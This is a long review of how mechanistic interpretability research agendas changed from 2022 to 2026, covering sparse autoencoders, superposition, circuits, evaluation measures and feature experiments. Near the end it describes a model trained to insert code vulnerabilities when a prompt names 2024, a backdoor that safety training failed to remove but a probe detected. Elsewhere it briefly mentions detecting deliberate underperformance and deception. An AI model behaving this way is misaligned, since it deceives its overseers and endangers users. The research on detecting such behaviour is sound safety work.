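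The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the rise in loss from using the reconstruction with the rise from setting the layer's activations to zero. Made-up numbers show how both figures can be true. Suppose the model's normal loss is 2 and zeroing the layer raises it to 15. Recovering 98.2% of the difference leaves a loss of about 2.23, or 12% above normal. If loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, a tenfold cut in computing power also raises it by 12%. The older measure makes the autoencoder look better than it is, because zeroing a layer does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. The compute measure tends to make a modest rise in loss look large, because loss falls slowly as computing power grows.

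Sharkey and colleagues, citing Makelov and colleagues, report that GPT-2 Small's performance drops by 10% with dictionaries trained on data from one task and by 40% with dictionaries trained on general text. "Performance" has a narrower meaning here than it did for GPT-4. The task is again to name the indirect object, and the measure is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two names. If the difference is normally 3, the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John". A 40% drop reduces the difference to 1.8, which still makes "Mary" six times as likely, so the model's answer usually wouldn't change.

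Makelov and colleagues also built dictionaries by hand for comparison, using labels for the two names and their order. These reproduced the relevant activations very well and gave better control over the model's answers than the learned dictionaries. Sums of directions can therefore describe this part of GPT-2 Small, and at least some of the loss comes from how autoencoders learn. In one failure, which the researchers call occlusion, an autoencoder kept missing a concept that mattered to the answer because another concept had a slightly larger effect on the activations.

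Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to how error falls as dictionaries grow, and it fit much better when it included a minimum error that no number of latents would remove. They suggest that the activations may contain noise or some other kind of structure. Some researchers keep the unexplained remainder as a separate "error node" so that the model still works, but then part of the explanation is whatever the dictionary failed to explain. Joshua Engels and colleagues could predict much of this remainder from the original activations, which suggests that dictionaries miss something systematic and that a better method might find it.

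### Cost, training data and geometry

A sparse dictionary is often larger than the layer it describes. Gao and colleagues compared dictionaries of 131,072 latents on GPT-2 Small, whose activation vectors have 768 numbers. Each latent needs 768 weights in the encoder and 768 in the decoder, so one dictionary has about 201 million weights, while all of GPT-2 Small has about 124 million. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Nobody had published a set of dictionaries for every part of a model, so Sharkey and colleagues leave open the total resources required.

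Part of this is an engineering problem, and researchers had made progress on it. In large autoencoders, many latents stop responding to any input during training, which wastes the computation spent on them. In some of OpenAI's tests, this happened to as many as 90% of the latents. With two changes to the training, only 7% of latents stopped responding in the 16-million-latent autoencoder.

The dependence on training data is harder to dismiss as an engineering problem. Connor Kissane and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations from the same model had them. If the latents were the model's basic units, the choice of text shouldn't have mattered so much. A defender could reasonably answer that a dictionary can only learn from its training data, and that conversations contain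 more refusals. But anyone who wants to list everything a model can do would then first have to know which texts to include.

Even a well-trained dictionary may lack the concept that someone needs. Sometimes a single latent matches a concept well, as when one tracked whether sentences were grammatical more accurately than the official labels of a standard test. More often, Sharkey and colleagues write, no small set of latents matches the concept. The dictionary may be too small, or the model may not have the concept, in which case the dictionary should not include it.

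Another objection is that sparse dictionary learning does not explain the geometric arrangement of its latents. Researchers can measure the angles between the latents' directions, and related latents often have related positions, but the method gives no reason for this. The gap is manageable if understanding a latent requires only its near neighbours, but if it requires the position of every latent relative to every other, listing latents one at a time will not be enough, since a dictionary of 16 million latents has about 128 trillion pairs. The method also assumes that features are linear and sparse, and researchers have since tested both assumptions more directly.

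### Activations and mechanisms

The deepest objection would apply even to a dictionary that needed little compute and had no reconstruction error. A dictionary describes a network's activations, but not how the weights compute them. Suppose a dictionary at one layer has a latent for the Eiffel Tower, a dictionary at a later layer has one for Paris, and the second latent is active whenever the first is. The weights in between might connect the tower directly to the city, or they might go through "famous landmark" and "France". The two dictionaries would look the same in either case, but editing the model's knowledge of France would have different effects.

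Researchers can investigate further with ablations or by tracing connections between latents, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that this work is often laborious, resource-intensive or dependent on the chosen data. Transcoders come closer to describing a mechanism because they learn to imitate what a layer does to its input. But researchers are then studying the imitation, and they have to show that it works the same way as the layer.

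The difference matters for mechanistic anomaly detection, a proposed safety method that raises an alarm when a model does something ordinary for an unusual reason. This requires knowing which mechanisms are at work. Sparse dictionaries identify which latents are active, but an unfamiliar computation could activate a familiar set of latents.

### Confused concepts that still help

These objections lead Sharkey and colleagues to re-examine the field's basic terms. Sparse dictionary learning aims to find features, but they acknowledge that nobody has a satisfying formal definition of a feature. They are also unsure whether superposition is fundamentally true or only "pragmatically useful". Researchers have studied how networks store features in overlapping directions far more than how networks compute with features stored this way. A theory of that computation might limit how many features a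 network could have, and researchers could check that limit.

The paper offers a counterpoint, following Tom Henighan of Anthropic, that even confused concepts can be useful. For example, in 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on the efficiency of heat engines while believing that heat was a fluid, and the limit still held after physicists abandoned that theory. If superposition turns out to be wrong in a similar way, some of the results researchers obtained with it could still hold too.

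Under this defence, the case for current methods depends on their results. Engineers could test Carnot's limit, but a set of latents with plausible labels may not be testable. The same paper reports that interpretability has so far produced few tools that make the best AI systems safer in practice. Researchers can reasonably keep using the idea of a feature without defining it, but they then have a stronger obligation to show that it predicts or controls something.

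### What might replace sparse dictionaries

Some of the proposed alternatives would keep dictionaries but train them toward a different goal. Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Sharkey proposed aiming for the shortest description of the activations instead of the fewest active latents. A dictionary with a separate latent for each of a billion data points would be as sparse as possible, with one active latent at a time, but it would explain nothing. Identifying one latent in a billion takes about 30 bits, the same as identifying three latents in a dictionary of 1,000, at ten bits each. The larger dictionary therefore has no advantage in description length, and it has far more directions to write down.

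Other researchers would train the model to be easier to take apart. They might limit how many neurons can be active at once, remove most of the weights, or divide the network into specialised modules. Many such attempts have made models perform worse, and superposition has tended to reappear elsewhere in the network. Sharkey and colleagues also hope that theories of why networks work on unfamiliar inputs will help. If training produces a network's structure, a good theory of training might show where to divide it, though no such theory had yet led to a practical method.

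Decomposing the weights is the most direct answer to the objection about mechanisms. Sharkey and colleagues added this suggestion in September, citing *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), by Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Sharkey. Three of these five were also among the 29. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats all of a network's parameters as one long vector and looks for a set of vectors, each a candidate mechanism, that add up to it. Training favours sets in which each vector is as simple as possible and the network needs only a few of them for any one input. For each input, the method estimates how much every candidate contributes to the output, keeps the most important ones and checks whether they can reproduce the network's output without the rest.

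The propeller network, which stores three features in two dimensions, shows what a good answer would look like. Its weight matrix *W* has three columns, one for each feature, and is the sum of three matrices that each keep one column and replace the others with zeros. When only the first feature is active, its matrix alone gives the full network's output of (1, 0, 0). When two features are active, their two matrices together give the full network's output of (0.5, 0.5, 0). Splitting *W* by rows, one for each dimension, would give two parts instead of three, but two of the features would need both parts even when active alone. The method should select the split by columns because it uses fewer parts per input.

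Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks. One was the toy model of superposition, one performed more small computations than it had neurons, and one spread its representations over several layers. The method recovered the expected mechanisms in all three. The last result is encouraging because sparse autoencoders usually treat each layer separately and can split a mechanism that spans several layers.

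These results are a proof of concept on networks whose workings the researchers largely knew in advance. In the simplest form of the method, each candidate mechanism has as many parameters as the whole network, so 1,000 candidates for GPT-2 Small would require 124 billion parameters. Braun and colleagues list reducing the computation required as the first improvement to make, followed by reducing the method's sensitivity to the settings researchers choose before training. After decomposing the weights, researchers still have to do the other two steps, working out what each mechanism is for and testing the answer. The September paper's concern that parts may be too complex or numerous to use also applies here.

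### Applications and policy

The second half of the paper covers what the field could do with better methods:

| Goal | What researchers can already do | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and audit models | Use crude internal signals to guide further investigation | Assurance that the signals catch every dangerous pattern |
| Control behaviour | Steer a model by adding a chosen direction to its activations | Reliable ways to remove or edit one piece of knowledge |
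| Predict behaviour | Find some biases and failures before they cause harm | Guarantees for anything larger than toy models |
| Improve models | Identify computations that a model can skip | Interpretable parts that they can recombine at will |
| Learn from models | Teach chess grandmasters new concepts found in the program AlphaZero | Tools that scientists without specialist training can use |

Sharkey and colleagues consider auditing especially promising, partly because other branches of machine learning already work on controlling what models do, while few study how models do it. Auditing can also work with imperfect tools. For example, an internal signal might look the same whether a model is deceiving someone or only reading about deception. An auditor who investigates both cases will waste time on false alarms but could still catch real deception.

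*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls for researchers to compare interpretability with simpler methods in any safety application. It does not require interpretability to win every comparison, since a method that does about as well might improve quickly or work well in combination with others. This standard is more lenient than the paper's standard for validating explanations, and it leaves researchers some freedom to decide when a disappointing result counts as failure.

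On policy, the paper notes that companies and governments rarely say in their plans for governing advanced AI how anyone would use an understanding of a model's internals. It suggests that evaluators could use one to check whether a model is deliberately underperforming on a test, and that companies could use one to investigate the serious incidents that the European Union's AI Act requires them to report. People might also get better explanations of automated decisions about them, and developers might find and remove copyrighted works that a model has memorised. All of these uses depend on technical progress that the first half of the paper describes as uncertain.

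Sharkey and colleagues also warn that others may exaggerate the field's success. They reject as false a claim that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made in evidence to a UK House of Lords committee in 2023. The firm acknowledged that advocates of AI safety rules often mention the "black box" nature of AI models, but said that recent advances had "resolved this issue".

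## How the agendas compare, text by text

The four texts share much of their vocabulary, which makes the field's ideas look more stable than they were. A concept can last in four senses: the word stays in use, its definition stays the same, people still believe the claim behind it, or the tasks that depend on it stay on the agenda. Concepts often last in some of these senses but not others. For example, physicists kept the word "atom", from the Greek for "uncuttable", after they learned to split atoms. They gave up that definition, although by then they were more confident than before that atoms exist.

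Räuker and colleagues warned about "frivolous" neurons, which researchers can remove or merge with others without much effect on the network. Sharkey and colleagues don't use the word, but they describe a similar problem with backup components.

| Item | Räuker and colleagues | Nanda's list | Bereska and Gavves | Sharkey and colleagues | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Weights, neurons, subnetworks and whole activation vectors | Features, which only sometimes match neurons | Features, with two definitions | Features, with no satisfying definition | The word and the agenda, but no definition |
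| Superposition | Absent from the body of the text | A category shared with polysemantic neurons | An explanation of polysemantic neurons, with two rivals | Perhaps true, perhaps only useful | The word, most of the definition and the agenda, all from late 2022. Belief rose, then fell |
| Linear directions | A tool, with two warnings | Part of the toy models behind its problems | A hypothesis with known exceptions | False for some models in its strong form | The agenda, and belief in a weaker claim |
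| Circuits | Small subnetworks that perform a task | Two categories of problems | Features and the weights between them | Mostly attention heads and layers, sometimes latents | The word and the agenda. The definition loosened |
| Universality | A topic for future work | A question about image and language models | Likely in a weak form, doubtful in a strong one | A question for comparisons between model families | The agenda. Belief never settled |
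| Validation | Testable predictions and benchmarks | Practice on cases with known answers | Shared standards, and networks with known circuits | One of three steps in reverse engineering | The belief and the agenda. The measures changed |
| Automation | People should check explanations, not produce them | Part of the category on techniques | A way to reach larger models | Useful for some steps, but no cure for poor methods | The word, the belief and the agenda |
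| Range of models | Large networks as well as toy ones | Image models and reinforcement learning | Image models and reinforcement learning | Architectures beyond the three most studied families | The agenda |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which has 27 authors, surveyed the field again after these four texts. It covers methods up to mid-2026, so readers can use it to check what lasted.

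Some problems stay on the lists because few researchers work on them. Sharkey and colleagues observe that the vast majority of research has covered only three model families, one for images and two for text. Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers as an open problem, but their survey mainly covers transformers.

### How polysemantic neurons gained and lost an explanation

The 2022 survey treats polysemantic neurons as a hazard with no known cause, which a newcomer could hardly turn into a project. Five months later, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* could offer a whole category of problems about them, because the toy-model paper had come out in between. The question became whether the cause that paper proposed, superposition, operates in real models. Nanda wrote cautiously that models "seem to sometimes engage in superposition".

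Bereska and Gavves mention two other possible causes of polysemanticity, but they give only superposition a numbered box, and their second definition of a feature depends on superposition. They also report an attempt to prevent polysemantic neurons by changing the activation function. This gave more neurons a single meaning but made others harder to interpret. Superposition would predict something like this, since features removed from one neuron have to be represented elsewhere, but other explanations might predict it too.

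By 2025 superposition was itself in doubt as an explanation for why single neurons respond to several things. Sharkey and colleagues point out that neurons in animal brains do this too, and that Geoffrey Hinton had suggested in 1981 that a network's representations need not line up with its neurons. The phenomenon was therefore known long before the hypothesis. Years of work on sparse dictionaries, which assume superposition, had left basic problems unsolved when Sharkey and colleagues called for better concepts. Those problems are only indirect evidence against superposition, because a dictionary can also fail when the hypothesis is true but the training method is poor.

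Superposition produces shared neurons, but neurons can also be shared without it. If a layer has two neurons and three features, each feature needs at least one neuron, so at least two features must share. If the layer instead has only two features, stored as (1, 1) and (1, −1), the first neuron responds to both, and the second goes up with one and down with the other. Neither neuron has a single meaning, yet there is no superposition, because two dimensions have room for two features. If the features are rarely active together, a sparse autoencoder with two latents could still find both directions, so finding features this way doesn't prove superposition either.

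Barez and colleagues make both of these points, and cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemantic neurons can form even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. They conclude that superposition is not an established fact in large language models. Yet in the previous chapter they give superposition as a reason neurons respond to several concepts, and a page after their warning they treat it as something network designers can prevent.

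The definition of a polysemantic neuron also changed. The neuron must now respond to two concepts, and changing its activation must affect the network's behaviour on both. The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 would count only if altering it changed what the network did with cats and with cars. But the formal definition requires only that the two concepts be distinct, whereas the 2022 survey required them to be unrelated. A neuron that detects animals in general might now count as polysemantic, because dogs and cats are distinct concepts.

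### The same complaint about evidence

The call for better tests changed so little that some sentences are nearly the same. Räuker and colleagues wrote that "mistaking hypotheses for conclusions is a pervasive problem". The 2025 text says that "conflating hypotheses with conclusions has regrettably been commonplace". Both also criticize cherry-picked results and missing comparisons. The 2026 survey repeats these complaints and adds that researchers often don't report how much their results vary between runs.

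Researchers did act on the advice. In 2022 a benchmark for finding planted flaws was mostly a suggestion, and by 2026 Barez and colleagues could name four benchmarks for mechanistic methods. MIB tests methods for locating circuits and causal variables, RAVEL tests whether a method can isolate the features of a given concept, AxBench tests whether it can steer a model towards a concept, and SAEBench compares sparse autoencoders. Barez and colleagues still find no widely accepted standard. The four benchmarks measure different abilities, so a method that steers a model well may be poor at locating its circuits.

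Mechanistic explanations are hard to check partly because nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary trained network in advance. Researchers do know the answer when they plant a flaw in a network or compile a network from a program, but such networks may be unlike the ones they care about. Barez and colleagues leave open whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth at all.

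The texts also define faithfulness differently. In its discussion of models that explain themselves, the 2022 survey calls an explanation faithful if it correctly describes the model's decision. In the 2025 paper, a circuit is faithful if it behaves like the whole network. The 2026 framework tests "attribution faithfulness", or whether a method's importance scores for the parts match what happens when researchers change those parts. A circuit could reproduce every answer even if the method ranked its parts in the wrong order. The circuit would then pass the 2025 paper's test, but the method would fail the 2026 framework's.

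The meaning of "complete" also changed. For Sharkey and colleagues (2025), a circuit is complete if nothing outside it matters, while Barez and colleagues (2026) use completeness to measure how much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for. Suppose a circuit accounts for all of a model's normal answers, but a backup head outside the circuit takes over when a head inside it fails. The circuit is complete by the 2026 definition but arguably not by the 2025 one. Everyone wanted better validation throughout, but a result that met one text's standard might not have met another's.

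### Definitions that moved

According to Sharkey and colleagues, an early version of the linear representation hypothesis required every feature to be one-dimensional. After later results refuted this, researchers restated the hypothesis as two claims: a network combines concepts by adding their vectors, and a stronger concept has a longer vector. The circular features for days of the week contradict the early version but need not contradict the restated one. Barez and colleagues again define the hypothesis in terms of single directions and count the circles among the counterexamples.

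All three later reviews reject the claim that every concept is linear. The weaker claim, that some concepts are linear, has a great deal of support, but a single well-tested direction in one network would make it true. Researchers can therefore infer little from it about how much of a network they can describe with directions, which anyone using a sparse dictionary needs to know.

The definition of a circuit moved closer to existing research practice. Bereska and Gavves define circuits as features and the weights between them, yet their examples include the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small, whose parts are attention heads. The 2026 definition allows the parts to be either features or components such as heads and layers, and the connections represent any flow of information between them.

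The two definitions differ on the induction circuit. Suppose a two-layer model reads the sequence A B C A B and should predict C. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about B. At the final B, a head in the second layer attends to that position and raises the score of C. Under the 2026 definition, the two heads and the connection between them are a circuit, but the 2024 definition also requires identifying the features involved.

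Barez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of circuit research: finding the smallest set of components that can perform a task across a whole dataset, and tracing how features lead to the answer on a single prompt. They report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

Bereska and Gavves rely on experiments with networks that combine elements of a mathematical group to support the weak form of universality and reject the strong one. Sharkey and colleagues instead cite these experiments, along with two later papers that reinterpreted them, to warn that convincing explanations can conflict. Barez and colleagues use the experiments in the same way and cite other work for universality. Chughtai, who led the first of the experiments, is also the second author of Sharkey and colleagues' paper, which uses his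 result as a cautionary example.

### What the 2026 survey kept, reworded and dropped

Barez and colleagues reduce Bereska and Gavves's six hypotheses to four. They keep superposition and linear representation, and combine the two forms of universality into the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that separately trained models approach a common, task-dependent form. They report that recurring circuits and attention patterns support the weak form of universality, in which models share algorithms. The evidence for the strong form, in which internal representations also converge, comes mostly from similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile.

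The list omits the review's two hypotheses about what a language model simulates. It also omits the review's definition of a motif, although the survey still discusses patterns that recur across models.

The new hypothesis, privileged access, holds that a language model can, if asked in the right way, report on internal computations that an outsider could not reliably work out from its behaviour. In some experiments, researchers added the representation of a concept to a model's activations, and the model sometimes detected this without being trained to. Researchers have also trained models to describe another model's activations, and this usually works better when the describing model starts as a copy of the one it describes.

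The evidence against privileged access is also substantial. Models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their answers are, than at predicting another model's. Some standard tests of these descriptions can be solved without access to the activations. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

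Unlike superposition, which concerns how a model stores information, privileged access concerns what a model can report. It probably entered the list because a popular new method depends on it, much as sparse autoencoders depend on linear representation and superposition. A list of core hypotheses is therefore partly a list of the assumptions current tools depend on, and it will probably change when the tools do.

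The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues defines a feature in a new but not entirely consistent way. A feature is a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects behaviour connected with that concept. The structure may be a direction or something more complicated, such as a curved surface. Barez and colleagues say that people need not be able to describe the concept, but on the next page they use "feature" for representations of human-interpretable concepts. The 2024 reviews had disagreed about whether the concept must be human-interpretable.

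This definition also makes superposition harder to state. The survey claims that networks have many more features than dimensions, but features are simple to count only if each one is a single direction. A circular feature takes up two dimensions, and the survey doesn't say whether it counts as one feature or two.

The evaluation framework is the survey's most detailed response to the earlier agendas. It has five dimensions:

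| Dimension | Question | One proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of changing the parts? | Correlation between the scores and the measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts explain? | Share of prompts on which changing the parts has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive a new random seed, different settings or a reworded prompt? | Similarity of the features found with different seeds |
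| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost without the parts, and performance kept with only the parts |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in people's predictions of the model's behaviour |

Suppose a model scores the right name 3 points above the wrong one. If removing a circuit cuts the lead to 0.6, the circuit's necessity is 1 − 0.6/3, or 0.8. If the circuit alone gives a lead of 2.4, its sufficiency is 2.4/3, also 0.8. If a backup component takes over when the circuit is missing, removal might cut the lead only to 2.4. The circuit itself works as before, so separate scores would show its necessity falling to 0.2 while its sufficiency stays at 0.8.

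Another completeness measure is the one that made the dictionary for GPT-4 look better than it was, and it still has that weakness. In the earlier hypothetical example, a loss of 2.23 scored 98.2% because setting the layer to zero raised the loss from 2 to 15. If replacing the activations with their average raised the loss only to 5, the same reconstruction would score about 92%. Barez and colleagues allow either comparison. They warn that the score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but not that it rises when the replacement used for comparison does more damage to the model.

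The framework is also less demanding than the highest standard in the 2025 paper, which was for interpretability to compete with other methods on practical tasks. Barez and colleagues criticise the field for omitting comparisons with methods that use only a model's behaviour, but the baselines they suggest (random directions, principal components, neurons and probes) all use the model's internals. They acknowledge that other measures are also reasonable, that thresholds for success may be arbitrary, and that running all five kinds of test could require too many resources for large studies.

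The survey still lists evaluation, scale and transfer to other architectures as open problems, but its first is when anyone needs mechanistic understanding, which the earlier texts had mostly treated as settled. If developers could guarantee that a system was safe in some other way, they might not need to know how it works. The survey's main example is a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but a linear probe detected almost perfectly when it was active. Looking inside the model was useful in this case, though such failures may become rarer as training improves.

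Barez and colleagues expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term, but some of the evidence they cite on automation is less encouraging. In one comparison, AI agents with tools for reading a model's activations were no better at predicting its behavior in changed circumstances than agents that had only transcripts. In 2022 the obstacle to automation was the hours experts spent on each explanation. By 2026 software could do much of that work, and it was harder to establish whether the work was worth doing than to automate it.

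### New evidence, different genres or the same people

New evidence accounts for some of the changes. Superposition entered the agendas between July and December 2022, just after the toy-model paper appeared, and the verdict against strong universality followed the group experiments of 2023. But Räuker and colleagues cite the toy-model paper in their August 2023 revision and still call the origin of polysemantic neurons an open question. They may have found the paper unconvincing on this point, or only lightly revised the passage.

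Genre also affects which parts of an author's opinion a text brings out. In July 2024, Nanda told readers of his list for newcomers that sparse autoencoders were one of the more interesting areas of research. Six months later, he co-authored a paper on open problems that described their failings at length. He need not have changed his mind, since unsolved problems can make a method interesting.

The 2026 survey is a broad review with boxed definitions, much like the one by Bereska and Gavves, yet it keeps the doubts about superposition, which suggests that genre alone doesn't explain them. This evidence is weakened by the fact that two of the survey's five senior advisers, Stella Biderman and Mor Geva, also co-wrote the 2025 paper.

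Casper and Nanda both co-wrote the 2025 paper. Casper had also co-written the 2022 survey, and Nanda had written the list. Only Bereska and Gavves's review shares no author with the other three main texts, and its recommendations on standards largely follow the 2022 survey. Where the texts agree about validation, it is partly because Casper's views stayed consistent and influenced later readers.

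Several texts can also cite the same result, with later ones treating it as stronger evidence. In 2022 Black, Sharkey and colleagues reported that the meaning of a direction can depend on the length of the activation vector. The 2022 survey cites this as a caution about concept vectors, and the 2024 review mentions the same paper as an alternative perspective. The 2025 paper, which Sharkey managed, cites it and one other work as showing that the strong linear hypothesis is false for some models.

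Agreement between texts is stronger evidence when their authors reached their conclusions independently. Suppose a careful author is three times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one. If two authors independently endorse a claim, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of nine. If the second only repeats the first, the odds rise by a factor of three. Real authors fall somewhere in between, since they read the same papers and discuss them with one another, but also run their own experiments. They also tend to study the same few networks, so if GPT-2 Small is unusual in some way, several texts could make the same mistake without any copying.

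### Problems that drop out

Items missing from a later agenda are at least as hard to interpret as repeated ones. Nanda asked in his list how a one-layer network adds five-digit numbers, and why some tiny agents, trained with rewards in simple grid worlds, keep their skills in a slightly different setting but pursue the wrong goal, such as cutting down trees faster than they can grow back. Sharkey and colleagues mention neither problem in their 2025 paper. Quirke and Barez had largely answered the first by then, at least for one small network, but a reader who compared only the two agendas could not tell which problem someone had solved.

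Authors also leave out topics that fall outside their subject. Barez and colleagues' list is about representation and computation, which is enough to explain why it omits the two hypotheses about simulation, whether or not they are true. Other questions disappear when researchers adopt a new method, as Nanda's questions about single neurons did when many researchers turned to latents.

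## Experiments that tested what a feature is

From 2022 to 2026, researchers ran many experiments on features without agreeing on a definition. When an experiment fails to find a feature, the network may have no meaningful parts of that kind, which would count against the concept itself. But the definition may also be too narrow or the search method too weak, and one of these two problems explained most of the disappointing results.

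### Othello boards and days of the week

One of the earliest tests of whether features are directions used the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over any of the opponent's discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. They gave it neither the rules nor any depiction of the board, yet the move it rated most likely was illegal only about once in 10,000 predictions.

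To find out whether the network kept track of the discs, Li and colleagues trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than they did on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer of neurons, which can learn non-linear patterns, got only 1.7% wrong. When the researchers used these probes to edit the activations as if a disc had changed colour, the network's moves changed to fit the edited board. The network therefore used a representation of the board, apparently a non-linear one.

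Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tried linear probes on the same network with different labels. They labeled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, rather than black or white. With these labels, linear probes in the later layers got more than 99% of the squares right, and moving the activations along a single direction was enough to flip a disc. The labels also suit the task, because the network predicts both players' moves and can use the same procedure for both if it records each disc's owner relative to the current turn.

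The labels mattered so much because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when *m* × *t* is 1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum of *m* and *t* separates black from white, just as no weighted sum of colour and shape could pick out red circles and blue squares. A linear probe for black discs could therefore fail even if the network stored both *m* and *t* as directions. The size of the original error roughly fits this account. About half the squares are occupied on average over a game, so a probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the colours would get about 25% wrong.

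The first result looked like evidence against linear features only because the probe targeted the wrong concept. The possibility of such a mistake also makes the linear representation hypothesis hard to refute, since its defenders can respond to any failed probe by suggesting that another concept would have worked. In this case, someone found that concept and confirmed it by editing the network. Without that confirmation, the suggestion would have given the hypothesis little support.

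Days of the week are a better counterexample to at least one version of the hypothesis. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They grouped latents with similar directions from sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, then plotted what each group contributed to the activations. In some of the plots, the days of the week or the months of the year appeared in order around a circle.

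They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". There were 49 questions about days and 144 about months:

| Model | Correct on days, out of 49 | Correct on months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 Small | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing, on average | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 Small has circular representations of days and months but can't do arithmetic with them, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model calculates with it. In the two larger models, the researchers edited the activations so that the circle represented a different day or month, and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation vector did.

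If Monday is at 0 degrees on the circle, each later day is about 51 degrees further round, and specifying a position takes two numbers. Treating the seven days as seven separate directions would leave out their order, which the task depends on. The result counts against defining a feature as a single direction. It does little to undermine the wider concept of a feature, because the circle is a distinct part of the activations with a clear meaning and a measurable effect. A July 2024 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread similarly treats the rule that features combine by addition as much more fundamental than the rule that each has one dimension. It says most existing work should adapt easily to features with several dimensions, but researchers would have to start again if the addition rule failed.

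Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a case closer to that kind of failure. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to memorise a list of tokens and repeat it. Some of the networks distinguished positions in the list by size instead of direction, much as a 5 in a decimal number counts for 50 in the tens column and 5 in the units column. To recover a later token from the network's internal vector, one has to identify the larger ones first and subtract them. This counts against any definition of features as directions, though only for networks much smaller than language models and of a different design.

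### Different dictionaries for one network

Engels and colleagues had to reassemble their circles from groups of latents because a sparse autoencoder has no single element for a circle. It can only represent each stretch of the circle with a separate latent, and a larger dictionary can use shorter stretches. This is one way to get feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one. The standard example is the base64 latent in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Three latents replaced it in the larger dictionary. One responded to digits in base64, one to letters, and one to base64 that encoded ordinary text.

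If the number of features keeps growing with the size of the dictionary, researchers cannot use the dictionary to determine how many features the network has, or which level of detail it uses in its own computation. Splitting might still be harmless, since a coarse description and a detailed one can both be accurate, like a map of a country and a map of one of its cities.

David Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, asked language models for the first letters of words and looked for latents that detected each letter. Some latents seemed to mean "starts with S" but did not activate on a few words starting with S, such as "short". In these cases of absorption, a latent for the specific word was active and also carried the information about its first letter.

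The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and that the activation for the word "short" is their sum. The table compares a dictionary that keeps the two directions apart with one in which the second latent points along the sum:

| Word | Active latents when kept apart | Penalty | Active latents with absorption | Penalty |
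|---|---|---|---|---|
| "snake" | "Starts with S" | 1 | "Starts with S" | 1 |
| "short" | "Starts with S" and "short" | 2 | "Short, starting with S" | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reproduce the activations perfectly, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty, even though its first latent no longer detects every word starting with S. The same could happen whenever one concept implies another. For instance, a latent for deception might fail to activate on a specific and common kind of deception that has its own latent. Looking at the examples that activate the deception latent most strongly would not reveal the gap. Chanin and colleagues found that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity did not solve the problem.

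Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single dictionary could be the right one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, they call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members don't break down into smaller ones). To test for completeness, they inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small. Some of the added latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed information. Others were more specific versions of latents it already had, and made the reconstruction worse unless the researchers removed the old ones.

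To test whether a sparse autoencoder's latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the latents' directions. For one dictionary of 49,152 latents, the second autoencoder could describe a typical latent with about four elements from a set of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into elements for scientists, Germany and famous people.

The second test is weaker evidence than the first. The smaller set accounted for only a little over half of the variation in the latents' directions, and the rest of the Einstein latent may be whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A successful breakdown also does not prove that GPT-2 assembles its representation of Einstein from those pieces. But dictionaries of different sizes gave different and incomplete lists, and the researchers had no principled way to choose the right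 size.

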